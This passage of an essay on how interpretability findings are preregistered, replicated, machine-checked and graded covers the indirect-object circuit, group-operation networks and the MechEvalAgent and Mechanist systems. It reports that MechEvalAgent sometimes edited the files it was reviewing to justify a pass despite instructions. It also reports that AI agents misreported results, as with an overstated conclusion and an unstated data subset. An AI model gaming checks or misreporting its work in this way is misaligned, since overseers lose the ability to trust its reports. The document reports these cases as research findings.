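The perfect scores in the other two stages rule out luck, but a shared flaw in the design could still explain them. Even if the 160 transfer tests were independent, their results would be consistent with a true success rate of about 98%.

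The figures can't be applied to large language models. In a companion paper, *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Bugaud studies Elman networks with up to 70 hidden values on *regular languages*, patterns that a machine with finite memory can recognise. Even there, a closely related mechanism works only when the answer can become final, as with whether *ab* has appeared yet, since nothing later can undo a yes. On tasks where the answer can't become final, such as whether the number of *a*s is even, the networks succeeded at most 7% of the time. A transformer has no single list of hidden values that it updates with every symbol, so it has no obvious counterpart to this mechanism.

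The procedure transfers to frontier models better than the mechanism does, but it supports a narrower conclusion there. Bugaud's claims are about a population of networks, and training 300 new members of it takes little computing power. Nobody will train 300 copies of a frontier model to test a claim about its circuits. Researchers can write 300 new prompts instead, but a successful prediction then supports a claim only about that one model on prompts of that kind, not about the model the next training run produces.

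### A registered test of the indirect-object circuit

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, registered a test of this sort on GPT-2 small. When researchers patch a name mover and measure its effect, they tend to assume that the effect would be the same if an S-inhibition head earlier in the circuit had changed. Patching one head at a time can't generally check this. Let $y(a,b)$ be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head outputs $a$ and the name mover outputs $b$, with $a_0$ and $b_0$ for the normal outputs and $a'$ and $b'$ for replacements. Kadu and colleagues measured

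$$T = \big[y(a',b') - y(a',b_0)\big] - \big[y(a_0,b') - y(a_0,b_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the name mover's effect after the earlier head has changed, and the second is its effect before. If the effect stays the same, $T$ is zero. In an exploratory analysis of three prompts, $T$ was typically 2.62% of the size of the name mover's effect.

They then used hashes to freeze the plan, prompts and code, and repeated the analysis on 24 prompts from eight templates they had not used before.

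| Registered prediction | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ is small in logits | Below 0.10 in at least 7 of 8 templates | Passed in all 8 (highest 0.018) |
| $T$ is small relative to the full range of the name mover's effects | Below 1% in at least 7 of 8 templates | Passed in all 8 (highest 0.88%) |
| $T$ is larger for the circuit's heads than for control heads | Larger in at least 7 of 8 templates, with 90% of measurements in each group above ten times the numerical noise | Unresolved (281 of 281 circuit measurements cleared the noise limit, but only 111 of 268 controls) |

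The plan allowed them to call the finding confirmed only if all three predictions passed, so they still describe it as exploratory. Without that rule, they could easily have reported two successes and left out the controls.

The first threshold was not very demanding. Kadu and colleagues disclose that they set it after the exploratory analysis, where typical values were around 0.01 logits, so $T$ could have grown tenfold and still passed. The second threshold was stricter, and it uses a different denominator from the earlier 2.62%, which would be roughly 0.4% on the new scale. The replication's median was 0.63%, so $T$ was, if anything, slightly larger on the new prompts, although a reader who compared 2.62% with 0.63% would think it had shrunk. A record should state the exploratory result in the same units as the registered threshold, so that readers can see how much margin the researchers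 allowed.

### When a prediction fails or the plan changes

Several other recent studies report what went wrong with their plans. One is *HiPACE* (2026), which studies feature absorption, where an SAE's feature for a general concept fails to fire because a more specific feature fires instead. The predicted correlation was negative, but the registered measure gave +0.41. The paper traces this to the number of features in each group. It then develops a new measure on one part of the data and freezes it before scoring the rest. It reports the original prediction as falsified and the new measure as a separate result, which seems the right way to learn from a failure without hiding it.

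*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) includes a registry of negative results, such as a relationship that appeared in 10 simulated worlds but failed to hold in 50. A plan can also specify when to stop. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) reports that one stage was abandoned before its causal experiment because the model had not passed a screening test on the task, and claims no causal evidence from that stage.

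Changes to a plan are harder to judge, because some are harmless and others undo the benefit of having one. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which tests whether models represent quantities as people do, had a plan registered on the Open Science Framework before its authors collected any data. The model then scored 50% on the registered prompts because it favoured one answer position, so the authors added explicit answer labels and reported both versions. In *Before the Word*, a stop rule forced the authors to compare different groups of items from those they had planned. They report in their list of deviations that they decided this after they knew the group sizes but before measuring anything on the new items. Readers need this timing to judge whether the results could have influenced the change.

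### Where researchers can submit a plan

Anyone can preregister without a journal, but registered reports need a venue that accepts them. The interpretability workshops are not set up for registered reports. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) asks for archival papers that report "obtained results rather than intended work", although it has a special track for reproducing established findings. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomes work at any stage but is non-archival, so a team could present a plan there, but the workshop would not promise to publish the outcome.

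Neighbouring fields offer more options for registered reports. ICSME's *Call for Registrations* (2026) describes a two-stage track for software engineering, run with a journal, and Coretta (2026), in *New Journal*, announced a linguistics journal devoted to registered reports, including exploratory ones. The most prominent option is *Nature*, which had largely limited the format to confirmatory research in neuroscience and the behavioural sciences. *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026) reports that the journal opened the format in June 2026 to all its disciplines, including engineering, and to comparisons of methods. An interpretability team could now apply, but few circuit studies will meet the journal's standard of importance.

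### Fields for a registered prediction

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) gives a good example of a falsifiable prediction that failed. Jiang and Zhang studied Mamba, a type of language model that carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. A probe had picked out units that respond strongly at the start of a text, and they predicted that at least three of four other measures would pick out much the same units. The table uses this prediction but takes the date and deviation from *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*.

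| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Exploratory or confirmatory, for this result alone | Confirmatory |
| Prediction | The components, the measurement and the expected direction | At least three of four measures agree with the probe |
| Threshold | A number, and the rule for combining several tests | Jaccard index above 0.4 for the top 10% of units |
| What would refute it | The result that would make the researchers withdraw the claim | Two or more measures at or below 0.4 |
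| Date | When the researchers fixed the plan, who holds the copy, and what they had already seen | Open Science Framework, before any data collection |
| Deviations | Each change, the reason, and what the researchers had seen when they made it | Answer labels added after the registered prompts gave 50% accuracy |
| Outcome | The result for every registered prediction, including unresolved ones | 0.07 to 0.15 on all four measures, so refuted |

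The record has a row on refutation as well as a threshold because a result can miss the threshold without counting against the claim. Kadu and colleagues' control measurements missed their threshold because they were too close to numerical noise, which leaves the comparison open. Jiang and Zhang found values barely above the 0.05 expected by chance, which contradicts their prediction on any reading. If researchers record in advance which outcomes would be failures and which would be uninformative, they can't later reclassify a failure as uninformative.

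## Recording replications, failures and corrections

Preregistration commits a team to its plan, but it doesn't reveal bugs in the team's code or explanations that nobody on the team considered. Other people have to test the claim to find those, so the record needs a place for what they did and found.

### Reproduction, replication and extension

In a *reproduction*, someone reruns the original code on the original data to see whether they get the same numbers. In a *replication*, they test the same claim with independent code, data or models. In an *extension*, they test something the original study did not claim, for example that a circuit found for one task also carries out a related one.

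Researchers disagree on what "replication" and "reproduction" mean. Lan and colleagues use them the other way round, so that a replication repeats "the exact same study" and a reproduction varies the conditions. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) call it a reproduction when an AI system tests a claim without seeing the original paper or its code. A reader therefore learns very little from the word "reproduced" alone. A record should state what the second team held fixed and what it changed, as in the table for three follow-ups to the indirect-object circuit.

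| Follow-up | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Variengien | GPT-2 small and the proposed circuit | The test (causal scrubbing instead of average ablation) |
| Nainani and colleagues | GPT-2 small and the task | The prompts |
| Tigges and colleagues | The task and the three-step algorithm | The models and the stage of training |

It should also state whether the two teams overlap. Variengien's re-test, for instance, brought in a new method but not new people.

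A record of what a replication changed is most useful when its result differs from the original. If someone reruns the same code on the same data and gets a different number, the cause must lie in the code, the software versions, the random seeds or the write-up. If they also changed the model, the prompts and the metric, any of those changes could explain the failure, and the claim may still be true of the original case.

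### The dispute over group operations

Lan and colleagues use two conflicting papers as their main example. Both study how a small network learns to combine the elements of a *group*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third, such as the hours on a clock with addition. Both papers mainly use $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the combined one. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds a number for the left input to a number for the right input, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

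Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every element of the group, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. A representation is *irreducible* if it does not break down into smaller ones. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores every possible answer $c$ by

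$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(abc^{-1})\big).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest for the identity matrix, which the product equals when $c$ is the right answer. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

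Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that the network rules out wrong answers instead. Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement moves object 5 to place 1. The first rearrangement moves object 5 to some place $k$, so the second has to move whatever is in place $k$ to place 1. In their example, one input adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on $k$, and the other subtracts the number for its own $k$. If the two values of $k$ match, the numbers cancel and the neuron does not fire. If the neuron fires, the correct answer does not move object 5 to place 1, and the network can favour answers that don't. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the cases where the sum is negative. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify any rearrangement. Mathematicians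 call the sets of rearrangements that share a value of $k$ *cosets*.

Stander and colleagues also went through the four lines of evidence for the matrix account.

| Evidence from Chughtai and colleagues | What Stander and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The logits correlate with the traces | The same correlation, but a network that counts shared cosets would also produce it |
| The embeddings are a look-up table of matrices | No sign of this, except for the representation that records whether a rearrangement is odd or even. The weights do concentrate on particular irreducible representations |
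| The neurons multiply the matrices | No sign of this, with the same exception |
| Ablating the parts the account predicts destroys performance | Similar results from a partly different set of ablations, consistent with both accounts |

### How a third team reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described the neurons correctly. For each neuron, the number it receives for an input $g$ has the form

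$$w(g) = \mathbf{a}^\top \rho(g)\,\mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are fixed vectors, and $\mathbf{b}$ belongs to a small set of vectors that the matrices $\rho(g)$ only swap with one another. The formula contains a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Many different inputs also send $\mathbf{b}$ to the same vector, so the neuron receives the same number for all of them, and this is the coset pattern.

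Both papers had missed how the neurons work together. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. This explained why the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned one four-dimensional representation far more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the more common representation and ten for the rarer one, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

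Wu and colleagues tested the three explanations by trying to turn each into a proof about the network's accuracy. They used an explanation to build an idealised network and calculated the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeded the others. They then calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right. The share of inputs that pass is a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The proof is useful as a test of the explanation, because a wrong or vague explanation gives a poor guarantee. The accuracy itself can be measured by running all 14,400 pairs of inputs, which takes about two seconds.

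They trained 100 networks on $S_5$, all with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either. Their own reconciling explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but gave no guarantee for roughly half. Many of the networks where it failed departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The reconciling explanation is therefore incomplete too, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks. They also warn against reading the 0% as a refutation of the coset explanation, since someone has to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and a more generous translation might have given a higher guarantee.

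A later proof supports part of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a similar network, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. The neurons in this network square their input instead of cutting off negative values, and the network trains on every possible pair. This is an extension, so it should not count as a replication of any of the three papers. The proof also does not cover the small sets of vectors that Wu and colleagues added to the account.

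### Why the two accounts were hard to compare

Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the other paper's task and architecture, so Lan and colleagues do not seem quite right that methodological inconsistencies made the two papers incomparable. The problem was that each paper went from a correct description of single neurons to a claim about the whole network's algorithm that its evidence did not establish.

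Stander and colleagues reported evidence against the matrix account. For example, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell when they replaced the neurons' cut-off at zero with the absolute value, which they argue the matrix account does not predict. Evidence against the matrix account does not prove the coset account, however. They also tested the coset account with interventions. When they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0%, and when they reversed the signs of both, it stayed at 100%, as the coset account predicts. But Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot hold, and the results went in the same direction. The intervention results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have counted against it.

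A record with separate fields would have made this easier to see.

| Field | Chughtai and colleagues | Stander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about single neurons | Each uses one irreducible representation | Each receives nearly constant numbers on cosets |
| Claim about the network | It multiplies matrices | It checks membership of cosets |
| Steps left unexplained | How the neurons carry out the multiplication | Why the network picks these numbers out of the many that would cancel, and what the bias term does |
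| Alternatives not ruled out | Other algorithms whose logits correlate with the traces | Other algorithms that respond to the interventions in the same way |

The two papers' entries in the first row are compatible, since a neuron can have both properties. The papers conflict only in the second row, and the third and fourth rows show that neither had enough evidence to settle the conflict. The row on unexplained steps would have been especially useful, because Wu and colleagues found the missing structure in those steps.

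### Who replicates, and why few people do

Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to work out why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones. They had good reason to make that effort, since the disagreement became part of a new paper with a new algorithm. Someone who had only confirmed the earlier result would have had much less to publish. Lan and colleagues describe checking small parts of papers as "cleaning work" that brings little prestige and competes with deadlines for novel papers. Disputing a paper can also be socially awkward. Stander and colleagues thank Nanda, who co-wrote the paper they disputed, for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

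Some authors re-test their own findings in forum comments, as Variengien did. Researchers also submit repeat studies to venues that welcome them, such as BlackboxNLP, or to the archives and journals for reproductions and negative results that Lan and colleagues list. Rival teams sometimes re-test findings during their own research, as in the exchange over SAEs on random networks.

Second Look Research, an organisation that replicates AI safety research, including some interpretability work, ran a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. The fellows encountered incomplete code, parameters that differed from those in the paper, and papers with no public code. Writing up a result sometimes took longer than the engineering. Once a replication works, running it on a newly released model usually costs at most about $5,000. The organisation plans to have a part-time undergraduate do these reruns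 as a pilot, and to publish the results even when nothing unexpected happens.

Successful replications may be the most valuable to record, because most go unreported, while a surprising failure can become a paper or a popular post. If a record lists no failures, the finding may have survived ten attempts to replicate it, or nobody may have tried.

### Checking by machine: MechEvalAgent

AI agents could change these incentives, because they do not need the career credit. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built one such system, MechEvalAgent, on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It receives a study's plan and report together with its code, data and a walkthrough of the code. Separate agents then go through pass-or-fail checklists on three subjects:

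- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and a fresh run gives the reported results. The agent that does the rerun may not see the report, so that it can't copy the numbers.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Only ten were repositories by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, of which ten were attempts to replicate published work and ten were answers to open questions. Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% at least one coherence failure.

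Human experts worked through the same checklists and found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. The system alone found 22.6% of the coherence issues, 55.3% of the reproducibility issues and 57.1% of the generalisability issues. Reproducibility and generalisability take people longest to check. Experts needed 2.2 hours per study on average, while the system usually took under half an hour for AI-generated studies and about an hour for those done by humans. Its verdicts matched the experts' more than 80% of the time, but average agreement fell to about 45% for versions that could not run the code.

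The 51 additional issues probably overstate the system's advantage. It ran three times, and an item counted as a failure if it failed in any run, whereas a single expert judged each study once. Many disagreements about reproducibility also came from a checklist item on redundant code, where the system penalised repeated blocks that the experts accepted. Such repetition is a matter of programming style and hardly affects whether a finding is true. The experts, who were three of the paper's own authors, did rate the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, so most of the issues it flagged seem to have been reasonable.

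MechEvalAgent caught an error that the human expert had missed in an AI agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the logits it was comparing, but all three of MechEvalAgent's reruns gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the reruns used the full dataset. The correlation was higher in the reruns and the circuits overlapped, so the claim itself may be sound, but the reported figure was wrong for the data it was supposed to describe.

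Two of the human repositories, both from published work, have documented failures. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, by Gandikota and colleagues (2024), reports results from probes and from tests of resistance to attacks, but the system found no code for training the probes or running the tests. In the repository of a 2025 study by Prakash and colleagues on how language models represent characters' beliefs, one notebook would not open because its file was incomplete. These problems are not evidence against the findings, but they stop outsiders from checking part of them, at least in the versions that Bai and colleagues downloaded in January 2026. The authors could fix both problems by uploading a few files.

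Another case shows a risk of using AI agents to replicate findings. An agent asked to replicate the indirect-object circuit found one that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, yet concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent's conclusion came from the published result in its training data. A person who knows the expected answer can make the same mistake, but current models have probably been trained on most of the papers that anyone would ask them to check.

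### Testing claims without the paper: Mechanist

Wang, Fang and colleagues (not the team behind the indirect-object paper) built Mechanist mainly to propose and test new hypotheses about AI models. To see how reliably it runs experiments, they gave it the harder task of testing claims from 16 recent interpretability papers without access to the papers or their code. It had to design its own test of each claim, with the help of a library of 32 standard methods.

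Three human experts scored Mechanist's experiments at 87.2% for use of data, 83.3% for design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code on its own scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. In one steering experiment, Claude Code replaced the method that the claim called for with a more familiar one, while Mechanist used the right one. Mechanist averaged only 67.4% on safety claims, the ones an auditor is most likely to care about.

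These percentages measure how well the system ran the experiments, not the share of claims that held up, and a well-run experiment can refute a claim. The scoring may also favour agreement. Under "analysis", the judges considered whether the conclusion matched the original paper or, if it differed, whether the system had explained the difference plausibly. A system that confirms a false claim needs no such explanation. For a record, the outcome for each claim would be more informative than the average quality score.

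### What a machine check can certify

A system like MechEvalAgent can certify that the files exist, the code runs, the numbers match within a stated tolerance, and the code does what the report describes. A system like Mechanist can add whether an independently designed test agreed with the claim. Neither can certify that the metric captures the mechanism or that no other explanation fits. Rerunning the code could have confirmed every number in the first two papers on group operations, even though both accounts were incomplete.

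The checkers' work also needs to be checked. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. MechEvalAgent also missed 20 issues that the experts found. In one, an agent reported a neuron's effect as an average over a whole task, but the figure came from translation alone. The experts made mistakes too. One criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification, but the code showed that it switched only after a load failure. The record should give the checking system, its version and the number of runs, and keep its logs, so a later reader can dispute the verdict.

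### Status codes

Pass or fail is too coarse for most of these outcomes. The codes below are a proposal, with examples mostly from the cases above.

| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | Nobody is known to have tried, as of a stated date | A newly published circuit that no second team has tested yet |
| Blocked | Someone tried, but code, data or access was missing | The probe results of Gandikota and colleagues |
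| Confirmed | The result came out again, within a stated tolerance | The coset pattern in the networks of Wu and colleagues |
| Confirmed, but explained differently | The result came out again and fits a rival claim equally well | The correlation between logits and traces |
| Partly confirmed | Some parts of the claim held and others did not | The indirect-object circuit with a repeated name (same heads, extra edges) |
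| Number corrected | A reported figure changed for a known reason | 0.66 became 0.72 on the full dataset |
| Not found | A suitable search did not find the effect | Matrix multiplication in the networks of Stander and colleagues |
| Contradicted | The result is one that the claim rules out | The AI agent's indirect-object circuit, which retained −4.2% of performance |
| Inconclusive | The test could not separate the claim from its rivals | The sign-reversal interventions on the coset networks |

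Each replication attempt should have its own status, a date, and lists of what the team held fixed and what it changed. The status should apply to one claim, not to a whole paper. Otherwise the paper by Chughtai and colleagues would get a single "failed" status, even though at least one of its important observations has held up in two later studies.

"Not found" and "contradicted" need separate codes because a search can fail even when the claim is true. Researchers may have looked in the wrong layer or used too weak a method, so the entry has to describe how they searched. A contradiction is stronger evidence against the claim, if the claim was specific enough to rule out some results.

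### What a failed replication should change

The first step after a failed replication is to add the failure to the record without deleting anything. The original claim and numbers should stay, with their dates, because other people have already relied on them. The original authors should be able to attach a reply, and the status can stay provisional until someone has checked whether the replication was at fault.

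The next field to change depends on where the failure happened. If the original code gives a different number, the result needs correcting. If the claim fails on a new model or new prompts, its scope should be narrowed. Only a failure under the original conditions counts directly against the claim, and even then a narrower version may still hold. For example, "the network multiplies representation matrices" would be marked "not found", while "each neuron uses one irreducible representation" would become a separate claim, marked "confirmed". Wu and colleagues built their explanation on that narrower claim, so withdrawing the whole finding would have discarded a useful result.

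Finally, the change has to reach the work that depends on the finding. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks use approximate cosets for modular addition, and that they therefore use the same kind of algorithm for modular addition and permutations. The second claim relies on earlier evidence for coset circuits in networks trained on permutations. The coset pattern has held up, but the coset account of the whole network has held up less well, so readers need to know which of the two the paper relies on. Lan and colleagues suggest alerting everyone who follows a claim when one of its assumptions fails. For this to work, the record of the later claim has to link to the exact earlier claim it uses, because a citation of the whole paper would not show whether the correction matters.

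## Grading the evidence as a whole

Few people who use a record will read every field. A manager deciding whether a monitoring tool can rely on a circuit will want a single grade, which someone has to derive from fields that support different conclusions. Proposed methods include tiers with entry conditions, scores that spread through a graph of claims, and checklists that a language model fills in. They differ most in how the grade changes when evidence is missing or turns out to be wrong.

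### Tiers and the weakest link

Mechanistic Validity is a framework for grading claims that a component of a model carries out some computation. It is a detailed worked proposal, but it has no authority behind it because its website names no author or institution. The website lists the taxonomy's last update as 16 May 2026.

Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria* sorts the framework's 27 criteria into five kinds of validity. The last two columns below come from Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, which applies the criteria to the indirect-object circuit.

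| Kind of validity | Question | Rating | Weakest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Is "the circuit" a well-defined thing? | Partial | No test on other tasks |
| Internal | Do these components carry out the computation? | Causally suggestive | No test on other tasks, no control for disruption by the ablation |
| External | Does the claim hold beyond the tested conditions? | Weak | No steering, no other model families |
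| Measurement | Can one trust the scores? | Partial | No confidence interval, no calibration |
| Interpretive | Does the wording match the evidence? | Strong | Other explanations remain possible |

The ratings help place each claim in one of five tiers. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a claim must meet all the conditions of a tier and of every tier below it to qualify for that tier.

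| Tier | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Ablating the components hurts the behaviour more than ablating a random set of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Ablating it hurts unrelated tasks much less. The main score has a confidence interval and a reference point. The result holds across two of prompts, ablations and seeds |
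| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, and it appears on new prompts or in another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new quantitative prediction, and have tested cases just outside the scope |

Two other verdicts are separate from this ladder. A claim is *underdetermined* if several explanations fit the evidence about equally well, and *disconfirmed* if a prediction failed or the effect was an artefact of the measurement.

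The weakest kind of evidence caps the tier. If $c_v$ is the highest tier that validity of kind $v$ allows, then

$$\text{tier} \le \min_v c_v.$$

A claim with excellent causal evidence but unreliable measurements therefore stays at Proposed, whereas an average would hide the measurement problem. The full verdict also includes the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope. These four lines are probably more useful than the tier, because a later team can use them to decide which experiment to run next.

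For checking a published claim, Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* sets out five steps, in a fixed order:

1. Find the level of description, such as "representational" or "causal-mechanistic", at which the authors state the claim.
2. Check that the evidence reaches that level, and lower the claim if it does not. A causal-mechanistic claim without a test of the circuit on its own drops to representational or lower.
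3. Flag every sentence whose wording is stronger than the level that remains.
4. Check whether the authors considered five standard alternatives: a general-purpose component, a mere correlation, an effect of the architecture, an effect of the prompts, and disagreement between discovery methods.
5. Check that the scope covers the model, prompts, ablation and sample, and names what nobody has tested.

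The framework's pages contradict each other. *Verdicts* ranks Triangulated above Mechanistically supported, but Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks it below. The same page places no published paper at the Validated tier, while Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* places two findings there, both about toy models. *Verdicts* gives the circuit for comparing years as a typical Mechanistically supported claim, but *Case Studies* puts it one tier lower. The audit procedure has five levels of description and the taxonomy has seven, and only two levels appear in both. A later version could fix these contradictions, but for now a tier name means little unless the grader also cites the page that defines it.

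### Claim graphs and scores

Tiers grade each claim separately. Lan and colleagues propose recording how claims depend on one another. In their claim dependency graph, each node is a claim, which can be as specific as the reading of one plot, and each link connects a claim to one it relies on. Researchers keep asking what a claim depends on until they reach assumptions they are willing to accept for the discussion. They can mark links as weak or strong, and people who disagree can keep separate versions of the graph.

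If every claim also has a score, a change to one claim can affect the others. For example, suppose a researcher ablates the three name movers, sees the logit difference fall by only 5%, and does not know that the backup name movers have taken over. The probabilities below are hypothetical.

| Claim | Depends on | Before | After A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No other head changes its contribution when the name movers are gone | | 0.90 | 0 |
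| B. The name movers normally supply only about 5% of the logit difference | A | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| C. A tool that monitors name copying can ignore the name movers | B | 0.72 | 0.26 |

Say that B has a 95% chance of being true if A is true and 10% if A is false, and that C has an 80% chance if B is true and 20% if B is false. Then

$$P(B) = 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.865,$$
$$P(C) = 0.80 \times 0.865 + 0.20 \times 0.135 = 0.719.$$

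Once someone discovers the backup heads, $P(A)$ falls to zero, $P(B)$ to 0.10 and $P(C)$ to $0.80 \times 0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.26$. An engineer who follows only claim C would get an alert even if they had never read about backup heads.

Lan and colleagues suggest computing such scores with Probabilistic Soft Logic, a system in which each statement has a truth value between 0 and 1 and each rule has a weight. The usual penalty for breaking the rule "if A, then B" is $w \max(0, a - b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values and $w$ is the weight. The software searches for the truth values that minimize the total penalty. If $a$ is 0.9, the rule pushes $b$ up towards 0.9. If $a$ drops to 0, the penalty is zero whatever $b$ is, so the rule no longer supports B but does not count against it. Lan and colleagues want a claim to become very dubious automatically when its assumption fails,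 which requires another rule, for example that claims are false unless something supports them.

In Lan and colleagues' sample application, the software estimates the degree to which each connection in a circuit could be removed without harm. From this it infers how close the circuit is to minimal and assigns a letter grade, with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. A value of 0.95 is a degree of minimality, not a 95% chance that the circuit is minimal. Lan and colleagues describe the output of such a system as calibrated confidence, but in the example they do not compare the values with how often such claims turn out to be right.

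Authors can also score lower on measures of this kind for being honest about their assumptions. If a claim requires all its assumptions to hold, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding, an author who lists three gets a score of 73%, while one who has the same evidence but lists ten gets 35%. Lan and colleagues stress that no graph is complete and that the scores are only suggestions for people to weigh. The links seem worth recording even without numbers, since an alert needs only the links.

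### Checklists applied by a language model

Lan and colleagues also built a small auditing tool that uses a language model to check whether a circuit's written explanation contains clear evidence for each item on a list. The model must mark an item as false if the evidence is missing or unclear. Their sample scorecard is for a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit.

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
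| Evidence found | Claims a minimal or sparse circuit; sufficiency; necessity; small circuit; robustness on new data; no cherry-picking; causal validation; null baselines |
| No evidence found | Several random initialisations; different ways of breaking ties during pruning |

The ten items are not equally important, so a score of eight may make the evidence look stronger than it is. One tick is for merely claiming a minimal circuit, and another is for the circuit being small. The missing test of ties could matter more than both, since Sheng and Fu found that a tie-breaking rule can create nearly all of the apparent agreement between two models.

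The tool reads only the explanation, not the code or data, so a false sentence about null baselines would earn the same tick as a true one. The language model may also have memorized the finding. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a Claude model begins its answer by recalling the published circuit and listing its head types. A grader that does this could award a tick for evidence that is missing from the explanation. An auditor can test for this by deleting the paragraph on necessity, for example, and checking whether the tick for it disappears.

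AutoMechInterp, an open-source benchmark whose site also names no author, uses fixed rules instead of a language model. Researchers submit their hypotheses and intervention results, and the software marks each test as passed, failed or not evaluated before assigning a tier. The same submission should always get the same grade, which removes one source of disagreement but doesn't prevent bad grades from bad rules. Unlike the scorecard, AutoMechInterp also distinguishes failed tests from tests that nobody ran.

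The untested ties would affect the claim differently under each of the three approaches. On the scorecard, the claim would lose one tick out of ten. In a tier system, the missing test could keep the whole claim out of a higher tier if that tier required it. In a claim graph, the ties would have no effect until somebody thought to add "the result does not depend on how the software breaks ties" as an assumption.

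### Checking the verdict on the indirect-object circuit

The case study's overall verdict on the circuit is "Causally suggestive, approaching Mechanistically supported". The evidence has two main gaps. Wang and colleagues gave no confidence interval for the 87%, so a reader cannot tell whether it is accurate to within 2 points or 15. They also did not test whether ablating the 26 heads harms performance on other tasks. The case study shows this second gap in a grid of three circuits (for indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and factual recall) and four tasks, with only one of the twelve cells filled in.

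That entry is wrong, however. It lists an 87% drop in performance when researchers ablate the circuit, but 87% is the performance that remains when they ablate every head outside the circuit. That result is evidence that the circuit is sufficient, while the grid requires evidence that it is necessary. The case study's dose-response curve contains the same mistake.

Several other details do not match the papers:

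- The case study has the logit difference falling by about 1.2 when head 9.9 alone is removed. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three name movers lowered it by only 5%, or about 0.18. The 1.2 may be a direct effect, measured without compensation by other heads.
- It cites Méloux and colleagues for other indirect-object circuits of comparable faithfulness. But their competing explanations came from small logic networks, and the two indirect-object circuits in their later study both matched the full model poorly. Wang and colleagues' own naive circuit would have been a better example.
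- It cites Miller and colleagues for faithfulness below 50% under other ablations, but leaves out that ablating edges could push the median well above 100%.

The verdict also depends on how one reads the framework's rule that unreliable measurement holds a claim at Proposed, because the case study lists reliability as "not reported". The circuit belongs one tier lower if a missing interval counts as a failure, but the published verdict stands if it only blocks promotion to Mechanistically supported. The second reading is more sensible, since nobody has shown that the measurement is unreliable, but the framework should be explicit about which one applies.

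### Whether later papers fill the gaps

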